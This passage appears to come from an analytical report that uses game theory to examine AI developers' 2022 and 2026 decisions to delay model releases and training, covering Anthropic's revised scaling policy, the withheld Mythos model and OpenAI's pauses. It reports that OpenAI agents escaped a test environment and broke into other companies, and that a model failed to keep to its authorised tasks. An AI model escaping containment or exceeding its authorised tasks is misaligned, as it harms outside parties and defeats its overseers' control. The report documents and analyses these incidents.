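| Pre-emption | Companies prepare to launch later | OpenAI moves its launch forward | Rivals launch when ready, since first place has gone | Launch schedules from before mid-November 2022 |
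| Unequal players | OpenAI prepares to release and Google holds | OpenAI still releases | Google releases reluctantly to protect its business | Google's estimates of how chatbots would affect search revenue |
| Learning about demand | Companies that expect a flop hold | OpenAI learns nothing about demand and keeps its plans | Google releases, even if OpenAI withdraws ChatGPT | Google's demand forecasts from before and after the launch |
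| Chicken | One company releases and the others hold | OpenAI waits and lets Anthropic go first | Google and Anthropic keep holding | Plans to stay out of the market if a rival entered it |

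## What happened when developers held models back again in 2026?

Anthropic and OpenAI held models back again in 2026. Both also delayed training, which neither Google nor Anthropic had done in 2022. They disclosed most of these decisions within weeks or months, so we depend less on what executives remembered years later. The models were more dangerous, too. Google had worried that LaMDA would say something false or offensive, whereas some of the 2026 models could break into other people's computers.

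### Why did Anthropic drop its pledge to pause?

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. This commitment did not depend on what rivals did. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that lacks it.

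Anthropic attributed the change to "a collective action problem" in the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argued that the danger from AI depends on every developer, so if a careful one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

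The old policy's great merit had been that it stayed just as strict when a competitor was careless, and Anthropic now treated this as a flaw. But Anthropic conceded that the situation it described "has not yet arisen", so its argument about rivals was a forecast.

Competition was only one reason. In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) said its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. It also doubted that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called the highest standard of security against theft "currently not possible". A company that had promised to wait for that standard might wait for years even if it had no rivals.

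Anthropic still promises to delay some models, depending on what its competitors do. The promise covers "highly capable" models, which it defines roughly as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it promises to delay its own until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it promises to delay until it is at least as safe as they are. It promises no delay if a close competitor is careless, or if it can't tell whether one is.

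These promises resemble the strategy of a player in a stag hunt who holds back if the others do. But the player in the earlier example had to believe only that its rival was slightly more than one-third likely to hold back, whereas Anthropic wants strong evidence about all of its rivals. The old pledge would have mattered most in the cases the new promises don't cover. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July and kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

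Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer served its interests. She called the change a strategic announcement "to show that they're open for business". That would also explain the timing, since Anthropic was growing very quickly. But the company was already holding back its best model when it announced the change, and it kept doing so for months.

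### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic published a 244-page report on the abilities and risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release the model to the public. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Mythos had found and exploited security flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Anthropic gave selected technology companies access to the model through Project Glasswing. *The Deferral Trap* describes the aim as letting defenders get ahead before less careful developers had models with similar abilities.

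Amodei gave a fuller account in October, while defending Anthropic against the critic Nathan Calvin. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese article about the exchange, reports that Anthropic had trained a model of this class by February and opened it to the public in June, when its safeguards were ready. Amodei said Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. By this account, no rival had overtaken Anthropic by June, despite the four-month delay.

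As with the first Claude, Amodei described the cost afterwards and had a reason to make it sound large. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepted that the decisions Amodei listed in his defence, including this one, had been expensive. But he thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them, in ways that weren't always obvious to the public.

The evidence for the Mythos delay is still much better than for the 2022 delay, because Anthropic announced the Mythos delay two months before it ended. Competitors could learn that the model existed and that Anthropic was holding it back. In 2022, OpenAI apparently heard only that Anthropic had a chatbot project.

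Anthropic also ended the two delays for different reasons. It released the first Claude after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, but it released Mythos, by its own account, once it had finished the safeguards. That reason is closer to Google's explanation for withholding LaMDA, that the product wasn't ready. By 2026 Anthropic was also no longer trying to hide what such a model could do, as it had been in 2022. The race was already well under way, and warning defenders was more useful than keeping the model's abilities secret.

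### OpenAI's pauses

In July OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused its frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI wrote in its September post *Path to Astra* that one pause, in the training that prepares models for release, lasted two weeks. The company restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

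Altman told reporters that this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced the pause. Even without a promise from its rivals, a company that has just been involved in a break-in has plenty of reasons to stop and check its systems, including the risk of lawsuits and of losing its customers' trust.

OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. It limited Astra's full cyber functions to a small group of testers, and the version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests. Google's AI Test Kitchen had also been a partial release, but it restricted everyone to a few harmless demos. OpenAI could sell nearly all of Astra to the public while holding back the part it considered most dangerous, which cost it much less than withholding the whole model would have.

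Later that month, OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

It also dropped its plan to launch Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, says the company decided this on the eve of its September developer conference, after the model had done worse in safety tests. Reuters, also citing the Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably kept to its authorised tasks.

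OpenAI's competitors kept launching models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of another outlet's article. In 2022, a single launch by a rival made Google change its plans within days. OpenAI's rivals had launched at least seven models by 23 November 2026, when Exame still described GPT-6.1 Astra as abandoned.

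That was only two months after the decision, and Google took almost four months to release Bard. OpenAI also had much less to lose by waiting because it was already selling Astra, whereas Google had no public chatbot when ChatGPT appeared. Customers may also not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so the model's safety problem was partly a product flaw.

A shortage of computers may have made the pauses in training easier to accept. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that demand for Astra was so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position can pause training and use the freed computers to serve its customers. But this can't explain the August pause, which began before Astra was on sale.

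### What can one company do alone?

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios, the signatories said that no single laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that pacing was "in everyone's interest".

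Axios called this "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because AI may be safer if everybody slows down together, but whoever slows down alone risks defeat. That description fits a stag hunt equally well. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would also prefer racing while the others slow down to slowing down with them, and Axios would need evidence of that preference. A petition signed by employees of the competing companies is, if anything, slight evidence that the companies would rather slow down together, although employees don't set company policy.

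Amodei proposed a division between what companies can do alone and what needs agreement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September.

1. Each company lets independent evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Amodei thought some forms of this would be legally difficult without government support.
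3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify it.

The step Anthropic took alone does little to reduce its lead. It is still useful, because evaluators could tell outsiders whether a company is keeping its promises, which nobody could do in 2022. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* also reports that Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, thought research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

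Amodei also wrote that proposals to slow down AI in 2023 had made "little sense", because researchers could have learned little about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument is in tension with his claim, seven months earlier, that delaying the first Claude had probably gained the world a few months. If researchers could have done little with extra time in 2023, they could have done even less with it in 2022. The months gained would have been valuable only if the delay also postponed later, dangerous models, but Anthropic and its competitors kept training throughout it.

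On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's launch, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a further proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called for a law that would, among other things, make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. This would limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and progress speeds up. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wanted developers to agree among themselves on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Each company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing the next limit.

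The two proposals suit different games. An agreement may be enough in a stag hunt if the companies can see that everyone is keeping it, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody also has to punish those who break it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI named neither a body to verify compliance nor a penalty.

OpenAI suggested that companies compare their progress using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. It decided to publish its own figures even though they would be useful to competitors. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the idea a week earlier. But each company measures perplexity on different text, and improvements made after the first stage of training may not affect it. OpenAI also calculates its figures from its own private code, so outsiders can't check them.

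### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the company wasn't satisfied with its security by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. For 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

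This was development restraint, and Anthropic began it without a promise from any competitor. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, which Amodei admitted would make up for some of the delay.

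Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see the training begin, but its writer still believed that the company had postponed something. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. No evidence that strong is available for the dates of the 2022 delay. The prospectus doesn't show how much the new delay set Anthropic back, especially since the company was releasing new products that autumn.

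Olle Häggström, a critic who wants companies to stop the race altogether, thought the 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposed that AI might reach a critical level of capability after six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while the legal waiting period Amodei wants would add 360 to 540. Anthropic presumably accepted a much shorter wait than it recommends because its rivals haven't accepted one, so its decision shows how much restraint it thinks it can exercise alone.

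Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, made a broader criticism. Amodei thinks his "race to the top" works better if Anthropic is in the lead, but he admits that being ahead also accelerates everyone else. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic draws its competitors into two races, one towards better safety practices and another towards more powerful AI, and that the second could easily do more harm than the first prevents.

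### The case against slowing down

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Chinese state media rejected it too. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times as calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Some people in the industry also opposed it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argued that Amodei had thought hard about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who would have the power to stop it. He expected the largest companies to write the rules and keep smaller ones out.

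Le Pogam's objection is a good argument against a badly designed law, but it doesn't show that the models are safe enough to develop at full speed. A slowdown could also be costly well beyond the AI companies. Axios reported that about 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

The argument about China is more directly relevant to the payoffs. If Chinese developers will go ahead whatever American companies do, an agreement among the Americans can't bring about mutual restraint. Amodei agrees, partly for this reason, that stopping altogether would be a mistake, but he thinks the American lead is large enough to allow some caution. He put the lead at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, so a six-week delay by every American company would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. It seems the companies could do this once and keep their lead, but not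 every few months.

### Does a more dangerous model change the payoffs?

A developer has more to lose from releasing a model that can attack computer systems than from releasing a chatbot that gets facts wrong. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, releasing is worth 5 if the rival holds back and 1 if the rival also releases. If any company that releases has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident, and would lose 30 from it, the expected loss is 3, which we subtract from the payoff for releasing.

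| Cost of an accident to the company | Expected cost | Rival holds: payoff for releasing (holding gives 3) | Rival releases: payoff for releasing (holding gives 0) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15 | 1.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | Chicken |
| 30 | 3 | 2 | −2 | Holding is dominant |

If releasing a model would do enough harm to the company itself, holding it back is the better choice even after a rival has released one. Fear of a race is no longer a reason to hold back at that point, because holding back doesn't end a race that a rival has begun. But a company can still avoid being responsible for an accident by not releasing the model that would cause one. OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-6.1 Astra off the market while Anthropic and Google launched new models fits the last two rows better than the first.

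The game of chicken, in the middle row, may help explain why Google launched four models while its two main competitors were holding some of theirs back. But Google may instead have thought its models were safer, or have planned the launches long before.

In the table, the company pays for the whole accident. In practice, much of the harm would fall on other people, such as the owners of the computers that a model breaks into. If an accident does 30 units of harm but the company bears only 5 of them, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. The result therefore depends heavily on courts, regulators and customers. In his November essay Amodei opposed any law that would weaken companies' liability for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agreed, though both thought liability wouldn't be enough by itself.

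Withholding a model from the public also protects a company less than it did in 2022. LaMDA could do little harm to outsiders while it stayed inside Google, but the agents that escaped in July came from a model OpenAI hadn't released. To avoid this kind of accident, a company has to improve its security, limit how it uses its own models or delay training them. If it delays training, it can lose part of its research lead as well as sales, a risk Google and Anthropic largely avoided in 2022.
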